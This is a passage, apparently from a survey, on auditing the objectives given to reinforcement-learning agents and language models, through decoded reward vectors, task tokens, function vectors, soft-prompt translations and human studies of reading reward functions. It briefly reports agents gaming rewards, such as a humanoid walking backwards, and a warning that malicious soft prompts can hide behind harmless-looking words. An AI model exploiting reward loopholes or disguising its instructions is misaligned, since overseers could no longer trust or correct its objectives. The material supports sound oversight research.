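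Nakshbandi and colleagues also plotted the decoded reward on a map of a maze. With the dense encoder, nearly the whole room around the goal had a high reward, so a viewer could find the right room but not the goal. With the sparse encoder, the reward peaked at the goal and fell off towards the walls. They also compared the decoded reward with the true reward in the movement tasks and with the straight-line distance to the goal in the others. The sparse encoder's reward matched significantly better in six of nine groups.

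They believe the sharper reward explains the better performance, but the evidence is mixed. In one large maze, success rose by 13.4 percentage points without a significant improvement in this measure. In a puzzle task, success rose from 15.6% to 22.0%, although the decoded reward didn't follow the distance under either encoder. Straight-line distance is also a poor guide to progress in a maze.

A sharper map is easier to audit, but it doesn't make the numbers in z readable. Nakshbandi and colleagues leave the meaning of individual features to future work. Some features do have an obvious meaning. In one test by Bagot and colleagues, each feature was 1 inside one region of the grid and 0 outside it, so each number in z was the reward for one region. With such features, however, the agent can't tell places within a region apart. Giving every state its own feature would solve that, but Touati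 and colleagues point out that this doesn't work in continuous environments, where the number of states is infinite.

### Encoders that are not linear

The methods described so far encode every reward function linearly, using the same fixed features, so adding two reward functions adds their vectors, at least before rescaling. Cetin, Touati and Ollivier (2025) argue in *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* that this encoding causes "reward blurring", because the features capture the broad structure of the environment and miss fine detail.

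Their alternative computes z in blocks. The first block uses ordinary features and gives a rough idea of where the rewards are. The second block's features depend on the first block, so if the rewards are in the top left corner of a room, the second block can use features that describe that corner in detail. In theory, two blocks are enough to represent any continuous mapping from rewards to vectors. In practice, the gain was modest. A simulated arm that had to reach exact positions earned about 15% more reward. Cetin and colleagues suspect that limited training data or simple test environments held the agents back more than the linear encoding did.

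The decoding formula still works after this change, because the features B(s, z) are fixed once z is known, and the auditor can use them in place of B(s). But the meaning of a number in a later block of z now depends on the earlier blocks, so an auditor can't learn what each feature rewards once and apply that to every vector.

*Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2024) replaces the formula with a trained decoder. One network turns 32 labelled states into a vector, and a second network predicts the reward of any other state from that vector. The two networks train together on random reward functions. The paper shows the true reward and the decoder's prediction side by side on a map of a maze, which is the comparison an auditor would want to make.

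With 32 labels, Frans and colleagues' agents scored 57 out of 100 on average, while an FB agent with 5,120 labels scored 24. The FB agent did better on tasks that rewarded moving at a walking or running speed. Results also depend on the random functions chosen for training, which were a mixture of goals, weighted sums and small random networks. The researchers call that choice somewhat ad hoc.

A trained decoder is weaker evidence than the formula, because an FB policy trains on the decoded reward, whereas the policy in the system by Frans and colleagues trains on the original reward function and the decoder only predicts that function. If the owner's objective is unlike any of the random functions used in training, the decoder may give a plausible answer while the policy does something else.

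Some objectives depend on the whole pattern of states an agent visits and don't assign a reward to each state. For example, an owner might want the warehouse robot to divide its time equally between the four places. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) extends FB to such objectives. The system searches for a suitable policy, but a map of rewards can't fully express what the owner asked for, so the auditor would have to look at the predicted visits instead.

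### What the auditor needs

Decoding requires the encoder B and a sample of states from which to compute E[BBᵀ]. A company that buys a robot and receives only the vectors can't decode them. Many systems train B so that E[BBᵀ] stays close to the identity matrix, which makes the simpler B(s)·z a fair approximation of the reward, but computing it still requires B.

The auditor also has to choose which states to decode, because decoding every state is possible for a maze but not for a humanoid. The auditor can decode all the states in a set of recordings and look at pictures of those with the highest and lowest rewards, or compare states that differ in only one respect, such as a robot in the same pose on a dry floor and a wet one. If the decoded reward is the same on both floors, the vector can't contain a wet-floor penalty. This comparison works only for concerns the auditor has already thought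 of, and no sample covers every state the robot will meet.

Then someone has to work out what the decoded rewards imply, as with reward code. In the warehouse with two labels, the shelf correctly has the highest decoded reward, and an auditor has to compare the two routes to see that the robot will cross the wet floor.

### Correcting by relabelling

If the auditor finds a mistake in the decoded reward, the owner can label more states and refit z. This takes little computation and leaves the encoder and the policy unchanged. Bagot and colleagues update z after every new label, so a person could in principle correct an agent while it runs. But each label can also change the reward of states the owner didn't mean to affect.

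Suppose the warehouse owner starts from the two labels and sees that the wet floor has no penalty. The owner labels the wet floor −1, then sees that the aisle still has a penalty and labels the aisle 0.

| Labels | z | Shelf | Wet floor | Dock | Aisle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf 1, dock 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| The same, plus wet floor −1 | (0.25, 0.75) | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| The same, plus aisle 0 | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

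The first correction gives the wet floor only half the intended penalty and makes the dock attractive. The robot still crosses the wet floor, since that route now earns 8.15 in total, compared with 7.7 through the aisle. After the second correction every label is right, but the robot stays at the dock. The problem gets worse if the owner changes the wet floor's reward from −1 to −10 in the code, as suggested earlier for a robot that mustn't cross it. The decoded reward then becomes 5 for the dock and 0.5 for the shelf.

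No set of labels can fix this, because with these two features the decoded reward of the aisle is always the negative of the shelf's, and the dock's is always the negative of the wet floor's. Any vector that gives the aisle a higher reward than the wet floor therefore also gives the dock a higher reward than the shelf, so the robot has no reason to go to the shelf and stay there.

The owner wouldn't see the problem in the system's own measure of uncertainty either. Bagot and colleagues keep a matrix of which combinations of features the labels have covered, and use it to decide what to explore next. After labels for the shelf and the dock alone, all four places are equally certain by that measure, because two labels are enough to determine two unknown numbers. Nakshbandi and colleagues warn that with 50 features, fewer than about 50 labels leave z undetermined and a few hundred can still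 give an unstable fit, so they use at least 10,000. More labels make the fit more reliable, but they can't add a feature that the encoder lacks. To add one, the owner needs an engineer to train a new encoder and a new policy, and then someone has to audit every vector again.

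## What if a task vector has no decoding formula?

An auditor can use a known formula to turn many zero-shot agents' task vectors back into rewards. Task vectors in other systems have no such formula. An agent may infer the vector from its own experience, an engineer may train it for a single task, or it may form inside a language model that reads a few examples. The auditor can still compare the vector with those of known tasks, train a classifier on such vectors, translate it into words, or insert it and observe how the system behaves.

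### Vectors inferred from experience

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one in a few attempts. *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) introduced PEARL, which the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a landmark and a frequent benchmark. A PEARL agent receives no description of its task. It records the state, action, reward and next state at each step, and an encoder turns these records into a task vector.

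Each step gives an estimate of every number in the vector, with a variance that measures its uncertainty. The encoder averages these estimates, weighting each by 1/variance. If one step gives 0 with a variance of 1 and another gives 1 with a variance of 0.25, the result is (0 × 1 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 0.8, with a variance of 0.2. The agent draws a vector at random from the resulting distribution, keeps it for a whole run, and then updates the distribution with the new records. Its early vectors are guesses about the task, so an overseer would have to check a new one after every run.

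Rakelly and colleagues could have trained the encoder to reconstruct rewards, which would have given auditors a decoder. But they found that the agent did better when they trained the encoder to help a critic, a network that predicts returns. In most of their test tasks the reward varied, for instance with a simulated animal's target speed. In one task, only the physics of the robot's body varied, so a context vector can encode the body's physics as well as the objective.

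The critic offers an indirect way back to the reward. The return from an action is the reward plus the discounted return from the next state onwards, so

reward ≈ Q(s, a, z) − γV(s′, z),

where Q is the critic's prediction for taking action a in state s, and V is its prediction for the next state s′. If Q is 10 and γV is 9, the reward is 1. But if each prediction could be off by 5%, the estimate could be anything from 0.05 to 1.95. Rakelly and colleagues don't test this use of the critic, and the subtraction would probably be too noisy to reveal a small penalty.

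### What the encoder responds to

A context vector may reflect how the robot behaved while it gathered experience rather than what earned rewards. Suppose every training record for the task "go to the shelf" comes from a robot that went to the shelf, and every record for "go to the dock" comes from one that went to the dock. The encoder can then identify the task from the places visited, without using the rewards. If a robot later wanders around the dock and earns nothing there, the encoder may still infer that the dock is the goal.

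*Robust Task Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2022) tested encoders trained on fixed recordings by giving them recordings collected by policies for other tasks. When the task was to run at a target speed, a version of PEARL and another method, FOCAL, almost completely failed to infer it. *Entropy Regularized Task Representation Learning for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes this kind of failure to encoders that embed traits of the recorded behaviour, and *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a further attempt to solve it. An overseer can test for the problem by keeping the movements in a recording the same and changing only the rewards. If the vector hardly changes, it isn't tracking the objective.

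Researchers more often check context vectors by plotting them and colouring each point by its task. *Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a high reward doesn't show whether the vectors carry information about the task. Its vectors formed four separate clusters, one for each combination of task type (reaching a goal or holding a speed) and direction (forwards or backwards). *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) plotted vectors for 15 tasks and found that the vectors for similar tasks tend to have large values in the same positions.

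These plots show an overseer which known task a new vector resembles. But to tell whether a vector in the "shelf" cluster penalises the wet floor, the overseer would need reference vectors for the task with and without the penalty, and the two groups would have to separate in the plot.

Engineers can also build the vector so that its parts have labels. *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer with Disentangled Task Representation of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) gave PEARL one encoder for the goal and another for the physics, and joined their outputs into a single vector. Training pulled each part towards a running average for its label, so all tasks with the same goal got nearly the same goal part. In a plot of the vectors for a simulated runner, different goals were clearly separate, more so than with ordinary PEARL.

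The parts also work in new combinations. A real robot arm had to push a peg into a hole that tilted in one of four directions, with 0.5 mm of clearance. It practised on one tilt to learn the part for real-world physics, then combined that part with goal parts from simulation for the other three. It succeeded in 73.3% of attempts. An overseer could check the goal part against the stored averages and replace it without changing the physics part. However, the method assumes that the parts are independent, and someone has to choose and label them before training, so an unlabelled wet-floor penalty would have no part of its own.

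### Tokens trained for one task

*Task Tokens* (Vainshtein, Rimon and colleagues, 2025) starts from MaskedMimic, a controller for a simulated humanoid trained on recordings of human movement. MaskedMimic receives its goals as tokens, which are lists of numbers that encode, for example, a target position for a hand or a short text. For each new task, the method trains a small network to add one more token, of 512 numbers, that leads to a high reward. MaskedMimic stays unchanged.

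The extra token makes a large difference:

| Task | Success with position goals alone | Success with a task token added |
|---|---|---|
| Touch a point with the right hand | 24.8% | 94.9% |
| Walk in a given direction | 2.2% | 99.3% |
| Walk one way while facing another | 3.8% | 88.7% |

The small network computes a new token at every step from the humanoid's position and the current target, so an auditor can't approve one vector for the whole task. The auditor can instead read the reward function and the network's input. For the third task, the input includes five numbers that give the direction to walk in, the direction to face and the desired speed. The auditor could change one of these numbers and see whether the humanoid responds as it should.

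In the direction task, the humanoid often learned to walk backwards. The reward counts movement in the right direction and ignores which way the body faces, so walking backwards earns a high reward and counts as a success. Reading the reward or checking the success rate therefore might not have revealed this behavior. When the task was to knock over a target, the humanoid sometimes backed up to it and spun round to hit it.

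Vainshtein and colleagues corrected both behaviours by adding goals that people can read. For walking, they specified the height and orientation of the head. For the target, they told the humanoid to face the target on the way and then gave the humanoid the text "a person performs a kick". The opaque token stays in place, so this shows only that readable goals can constrain it, and not whether the agent uses the token's information correctly. Correcting the reward itself requires retraining the small network, and each training run in the study took one to two days on one graphics chip.

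### Vectors inside language models

A language model given the pairs Japan–Tokyo and Chile–Santiago, followed by Egypt, will usually answer Cairo, even without an instruction to name capitals. Researchers can extract a task vector by copying the model's activations, its internal numbers, at the last token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) before the answer. When they paste the copy into the model as it processes a prompt without examples, the model often still performs the task.

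A function vector is a variant built from attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. To find the relevant heads, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples so that the examples no longer show the task. They then restore one head's usual output at a time and measure how much more likely the correct answer becomes. They sum the average outputs of the most helpful heads to get the function vector, which they add to the model's activations. How such vectors encode a task is still unclear. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that they are weighted sums of the examples in the prompt.

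Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared vectors from examples with vectors from written instructions on 50 datasets. Both kinds worked, and in the best models, adding an instruction vector to a prompt with no instructions raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. But the two kinds came mostly from different attention heads. Of the 20 most helpful heads for each, the two kinds shared only seven in models with 3 billion parameters and only four in models with 8 billion.

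Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, which suggests that they carry different information. Part of the gain may come from a stronger intervention, since in some models adding the same vector twice did about as well. Davidson and colleagues also say they can't rule out a common representation that their method missed. Still, an overseer with a detector for tasks given through examples shouldn't assume it will work when a user gives the task as an instruction.

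### Recognising a task and performing it

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a label, such as the name of the task, from a vector. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations from Google's Gemma 3 models during 14 simple tasks. Once the prompt contained a full example, the probes identified the task almost perfectly at nearly every formatting token, such as the "Q" before each question.

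They then pasted the same activations into prompts without examples. Activations from the colon just before the answer usually made the model perform the task, while those from most other formatting tokens had almost no effect. So a probe can find task information in places where it doesn't control the answer, at least when researchers transfer the activation of one token at one layer.

The effect of an inserted vector can also wear off. When a prompt called for several different tasks in a row, the vector from the first colon mainly helped with the first task. In two counting tasks, vectors taken after 32 examples recovered less than half of the accuracy the examples gave. An overseer who inserts a vector and checks only the first word of the answer could badly misjudge what the vector does.

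Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, measured how well a model's activations separate similar tasks. Six tasks involved picking out a type of word from a sentence, such as the first noun, and six involved logical operations on binary numbers. They predicted each activation's task by majority vote among its ten nearest neighbours. The task decodability score is the share of correct predictions.

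Tasks with higher scores generally had more accurate answers, in several models from two families. Inserting the right vector also helped more on these tasks, by up to about 14%, compared with about 2% on tasks whose activations overlapped. But changes to the model or the prompt show that the score and the accuracy can come apart:

| Change to Llama 3.1 8B | Word tasks: score | Word tasks: accuracy | Binary tasks: score | Binary tasks: accuracy |
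|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| Further training of the first 10 layers | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Further training of the last 10 layers | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| A more informative prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

With the better prompt, the word tasks were almost perfectly recognisable, but the model got only about a third of the answers right. Training the last layers raised accuracy on the binary tasks by 40 percentage points without changing the score. Han and colleagues add that the score is informative only if the set includes easily confused tasks.

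### Turning vectors into words

A soft prompt is a list of trained vectors that a language model processes as if they were text at the start of its input. It resembles a task token, except that the vectors around it stand for words. An obvious way to read a soft prompt is to replace each vector with the word whose vector is nearest.

In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed that the words nearest to a soft prompt's vectors can misrepresent its task. They trained soft prompts for five classification tasks with GPT-2 Large while also pulling the vectors towards a chosen text. The 62 texts they used included instructions for other tasks and random sentences. On four of the five tasks, the nearest words matched the chosen text with an average overlap of at least 94%, and accuracy fell by 2% or less compared with unrestricted prompts. A prompt that classified film reviews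 as positive or negative could therefore read like an instruction for a different task. The effect was stronger in larger models, and Khashabi and colleagues warn that an attacker could hide a malicious prompt behind harmless words.

Newer methods train a model to do the translation. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on soft prompts for 539 tasks, paired with written task descriptions. To test a translation, they gave it to a language model as its only instruction and compared the model's answers with the correct ones. The translations scored 0.22 on a measure of word overlap, 32% of the soft prompts' score of about 0.7. An earlier method, InSPEcT, reached 13%.

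About 84% of the translations did at least as well as a generic prompt with no information about the task. The true descriptions scored only a little higher than the translations, so much of the gap to 0.7 probably comes from what a short description leaves out. Kongsomjit and colleagues say their translator learned to name the task but not to describe how the soft prompt solves it, because its training descriptions didn't cover that.

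Some translations were fluent but wrong. For a soft prompt that sorted film reviews into five grades from terrible to great, the translation described sorting tweets into invitations, requests to retweet and other information. A reader who didn't already know the task would not be able to tell from the wording that the translation was wrong.

A translation can also score well for reasons that have little to do with the vector. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) had an image model describe objects with a soft prompt active, then condensed the descriptions into a written prompt. That prompt scored 12.5 points at finding objects in images, but one produced the same way without the soft prompt scored 12.2. On aerial images, the soft prompt added 4.1 points. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raises the related problem that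 models that describe activations may be repeating the input text or drawing on their own knowledge.

### Plausible and faithful descriptions

A description of a task vector is plausible if it fits what people know about the task and the behaviour, and faithful if it correctly identifies what the vector contributes. An overseer can test whether a description is faithful by changing the thing it describes and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

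Natural language autoencoders, a recent design described in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), make such edits easier. They pair a network that turns an activation into text with a second network that turns the text back into an activation. Accurate reconstruction shows that the text preserves information, but not that a human reader would understand it correctly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an earlier decoder by Chalnev whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Unique serial numbers would also identify the right activation, without describing what it represents. Simple probes were better than the decoder at classifying the same activations.

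*VERS* (2026) uses an autoencoder of this kind to steer a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B. It turns activations into text, edits the text, converts both versions back, and builds a steering direction from them, which it adds to the model's activations at paragraph breaks. The study compares this direction with one computed without any text. This control matters because if both work equally well, the steering is weak evidence that the text described the activations accurately.

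Even a successful edit can leave a description's specific claim untested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses a description that says a model believes it is being tested. Manipulating the activation may change the model's behaviour as the description predicts, but the manipulation would have the same effect if the activation instead encoded that the prompt looks artificial or has the format of a benchmark.

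In the warehouse, suppose a description says that a vector makes the robot avoid wet floors. The overseer removes that phrase, converts the text back into a vector, and the robot starts to cross the wet patch. This fits the description, but the patch is also shiny, and the vector might make the robot avoid shiny floors. To separate the two explanations, the overseer has to restore the original vector and test it on floors where they predict different routes:

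| Floor on the shortest route | If the vector avoids wet floors | If the vector avoids shiny floors |
|---|---|---|
| Wet and shiny | Goes round | Goes round |
| Dry and shiny | Crosses | Goes round |
| Wet and dull | Goes round | Crosses |

Only the last two rows help, and the overseer will think of them only after suspecting that shininess might matter.

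## How well do people predict behaviour from each form?

To check an objective, an overseer has to predict what the agent will do with it. Researchers have tested how well people do this, mostly with reward functions and sometimes with goals or demonstrations. The raters in the BIRD study and the participants in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) judged whether behaviour looked right in videos of trained agents, so their scores don't show whether anyone could have predicted it. Other studies asked people to write, choose or interpret the objective itself.

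### Experts who write a reward function

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience an hour to train an agent in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Seventeen of them were PhD students. The grid has food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it can't eat while it is thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks. The aim is for the agent to be hungry for as few steps as possible in a 200-step run.

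Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function made of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A reward of 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise expresses the aim exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of participants added other rewards or penalties.

Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy for each submitted function and compared it with the best policy for the real aim. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 functions (83%) encoded the task correctly, but only 14 (47%) did when food and water were in opposite corners. The other 16 experts failed even though the reward function had only four numbers and they could train an agent, watch the result and try again.

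The main cause was that participants judged the situations one at a time. In 83% of sessions, people said something to the effect that one situation is best, another is worst and the numbers should follow that order. One of them arrived at this function:

| The agent's situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |

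Each number looks reasonable, but the agent maximises a sum, and its best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever. A rough calculation that ignores discounting shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps away, as it is for opposite corners of the smaller of the two grids in the study. The agent walks there without getting thirsty, eats for ten steps, gets thirsty and walks back. It earns

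9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 3.7

over 28 steps, whereas drinking for 28 steps earns 8.4. This is also a lucky trip, because the agent would get thirsty before reaching the food 61% of the time. If the food is only three steps away, a similar trip earns 0.9 + 10 − 3 = 7.9 over 16 steps, and drinking for 16 steps earns 4.8. An expert who tests these numbers with the food nearby could easily conclude that they work.

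Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards add up over time. One who did said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, yet the function Booth and colleagues tested for this participant gave a reward of +0.5 in that situation. The function failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of experts (15 of 22) overfitted their reward functions, meaning that they tailored them to one algorithm or its settings. The 22 had each tried several functions and submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts. Each of the 15 had dropped a function that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant dropped a function that kept the agent fed for about 138,000 of a million training steps and submitted one that kept it fed for about 1,000 with the same algorithm.

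In a separate computer experiment, researchers ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well an agent did while learning from them, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.07, so a function's success with one setting barely predicted its success with the other. When an overseer judges a reward function by watching one agent train on it, the judgement therefore depends partly on the agent's settings.

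The study used a single artificial task with a known measure of success, which many real tasks lack. The researchers shrank the grid after the first 12 participants struggled. In the larger grid, 4 of 12 functions passed with food and water in opposite corners, compared with 10 of 18 in the smaller one. Participants could also win a bonus for a high-scoring agent, which may have encouraged some of them to favour fast learning over a faithful objective.

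### Choosing between two reward functions

An auditor usually reads a reward function that someone else wrote. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) asked 11 practitioners to judge such functions in the same grid world. Participants received a domain expert's ranking of 12 recorded runs, with videos, then compared reward functions two at a time and chose the one that better matched the expert's preferences. A choice counted as correct if agents trained on that function did better at the real aim than agents trained on the other.

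Participants chose correctly 65% of the time when given only the functions, the ranking and the videos. Guessing would give 50%, and six of the 11 participants did no better than that. One wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

In the other two conditions, participants also saw a score that Muslimani and colleagues call the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some runs by preference, and the reward function and discount factor rank the same runs by return. The coefficient measures how well the rankings agree, pair by pair:

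coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward function's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The result is 1 if the rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

The example is a self-driving car with four possible outcomes. One is a gamble in which the car arrives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time. Its average return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

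| Outcome | Return | Rank by return | A person's likely rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives safely | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| The gamble | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crashes | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Four outcomes make six pairs. Five are in the same order in both rankings, and one (the gamble and staying parked) is reversed. There are no ties, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

The reversed pair also shows the auditor what to fix. If the penalty for a crash were 100, the gamble would average −1, staying parked would score higher, and the coefficient would rise to 1. But a car that crashes 5% of the time would average 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 under the new penalty, so it would still drive. If the owner finds a 5% risk unacceptable too, the perfect coefficient is misleading, because nobody ranked that outcome. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend ranking runs with clearly different behaviour.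 In their grid world, scores based on 12 runs closely tracked scores based on 1,200.

Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the coefficient. Neither does potential-based shaping, as long as the runs in each pair start from the same situation or the same mix of situations.

| What participants saw | Correct choices | Workload (1 to 7) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.2 | 11.0 minutes |
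| Plus the coefficient | 93% | 2.0 | 5.6 minutes |
| Plus the coefficient and a plot of both rankings | 95% | 1.8 | 6.6 minutes |

The improvements in accuracy and workload were statistically significant, but the time savings were not. Three participants chose perfectly without any help.

This evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The researchers generated the ranking of runs from the real measure of success instead of asking a domain expert, and the same measure determined which choices were right. A participant could therefore get nearly everything right by picking the function with the higher coefficient, without reading either function. An expert's ranking would contain mistakes, and producing it would take time that the researchers didn't count. Most participants said that the coefficient improved their understanding of the reward functions, but the researchers didn't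 ask them to predict what an agent would do.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), another 11 practitioners corrected a reward function instead of choosing one. They adjusted the eight weights of the reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. This time a person, one of the authors, provided the preferences by comparing pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. All 11 participants could see the return of each run under their current weights, and six also saw the coefficient.

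Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad in 63% of runs for the group with the coefficient and 20% for the group without it (p = 0.042). The five people without it could have calculated it themselves by counting pairs, so a simple summary seems to have helped a lot. But the result depends on very few people. The control group's average and standard error match those of one complete success and four complete failures. Participants with the coefficient reported a 30% lower workload, though they still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for those without it.

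### Goals and rewards for non-experts

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) compared two forms of objective directly. Its 30 main participants came from an online platform, and 21 had never taken a course in AI. The tasks involved a robot that moves a suitcase, a robot that stacks blocks, and a self-driving car that must carry a passenger and charge its battery.

Fifteen participants watched a video of each task and wrote an objective that would produce the same behaviour. For a goal, they selected the facts that should be true at the end. For a reward function, they filled in a table of scores for taking an action while a fact is true, such as 50 points for ending the task while the robot is holding the suitcase. Another 15 participants read an objective and picked the matching behaviour from three videos. The researchers also ran two smaller variants of the writing task.

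| What participants did | Answers for each form | Goals correct | Rewards correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote an objective to match a video | 45 | 18% | 47% |
| The same, with animations showing when facts become false | 15 | 73% | 67% |
| The same, for one task, with scores for facts alone | 15 | 67% | 67% |
| Picked the video that matches an objective | 45 | 93% | 91% |

Rani and colleagues had expected goals to be easier, but in the main study people often included facts that were true only partway through the task. For example, they selected "the robot is holding the suitcase" although the robot puts the suitcase down before the end, which makes the goal impossible to reach. Rani and colleagues explain the errors this way in the text, but label the incorrect goals as incomplete in the results table. Animations that showed facts becoming false seem to have fixed most of these errors, though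 only five people took part in that variant.

A score for an intermediate step did less damage in these tasks, though such scores can backfire, as in the parcel example.

Participants who wrote a correct objective usually included more than they needed. Of the 45 reward functions in the main study, 16 were correct with unnecessary entries, four were correct but underspecified, and one was correct and as short as possible. The study can't show whether goals are underspecified more often than rewards, because it counted a goal that left out a necessary fact as wrong. Participants also copied behaviour from a video instead of expressing their own wishes, so they couldn't forget to mention a wish.

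Participants strongly preferred goals to reward functions, and 87% found goals easier in both the writing and reading tasks. Writing a reward function took 149 seconds on average, compared with 82 for a goal, and participants rated the workload at 12.7 for reward functions and 9.4 for goals on a scale from 0 to 20. In the reading task, however, time and workload were about the same for both forms. An owner's preference for one form is therefore poor evidence that they make fewer mistakes with it.

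Non-experts matched 91% of reward functions to the right behaviour, while practitioners in the Hungry Thirsty grid world chose the better of two functions only 65% of the time. The tasks probably explain the difference. Rani and colleagues gave the non-experts short tasks without chance events, described by six or seven facts, and they only had to recognise the right video. In Hungry Thirsty, a reader has to add up rewards over a long run in which the agent becomes thirsty at random. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary and warn that they may not hold in more complex settings.

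### Ways to show a reward function

An overseer can read an explanation of a reward function instead of its original form. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) compared many ways of explaining reward functions to people. Giving the reward information directly worked well for both simple and complex functions. But people understood functions with more features less well and found them more work, and complete or nearly complete information was also associated with a higher workload. Among the indirect methods, abstractions, which group related features, supported understanding best and were associated with a lower workload for complex functions.

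Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, generated abstractions automatically. Their method groups situations with similar rewards and balances two quantities. Complexity is the number of bits of information about the situation that a description keeps. Distortion is the error that a person would make by predicting rewards from the description. For the warehouse, if the robot is equally likely to be in each of the four places and distortion is the average squared error, the options include these:

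| What the owner learns | Complexity | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| A reward for each of the four places | 2 bits | 0 |
| Shelf +1, wet floor −1, elsewhere 0 | 1.5 bits | 0 |
| Wet floor −1, elsewhere 0.33 on average | 0.81 bits | 0.17 |
| An average of 0 for the whole warehouse | 0 bits | 0.5 |

The second description is simpler than the first and keeps all of its information. The third still includes the warning about the wet floor but no longer shows that the robot should go to the shelf.

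In experiments with a grid and with a game about collecting coloured samples, people reported more workload when complexity was higher, and they knew less about what the reward function valued when distortion was higher. Higher distortion also made them worse at judging what the agent should do in the grid, but this effect was not significant in the colour game. Sanneman and colleagues point to the game's more complicated display to explain the difference. In *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) statistically analysed several measures of agreement between people and agents and found a similar split. One component was how closely a person's features and weights match the agent's, and the other was how closely the resulting policies match, so a person who knows the weights may still predict the wrong behaviour.

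Grouping by similar reward can hide a small reward that the agent collects many times. In the parcel example, grouping the reward of 1 for holding the parcel with the reward of 0 for doing nothing introduces only a small error, but it hides the term that stops the robot from delivering.

Another option is to break the agent's expected return into parts. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 124 non-experts, and *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a fuller account. The agent controlled a tank in a simple strategy game. Participants predicted which object it would attack at each of 14 decisions, then saw what it did. One group saw no explanation of the choice, while the others saw reward bars, saliency maps, or both. The bars showed how much future reward of each type the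 agent expected from each possible attack, and the maps highlighted the parts of the game that most influenced those expectations.

People who saw reward bars gave better descriptions of the agent's method at the end, but they found the task more mentally demanding than people who saw only saliency maps did. The bars also exposed a fault in the agent, which predicted heavy penalties for damaging its own side even when it was about to attack an enemy. Only eight participants described this fault, and all of them had seen the bars.

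Predictions did not improve in the same way. Accuracy varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group clearly got better with practice. At three decisions, the group with no explanations did best and the group with both did worst, apparently because its members tried to take too much into account. The reward bars helped at the decisions involving enemy tanks. The agent ignored an enemy tank that was attacking a friendly city, which surprised most participants. None of its six reward types covered tanks, so a list of those types would have given a careful reader a strong hint.

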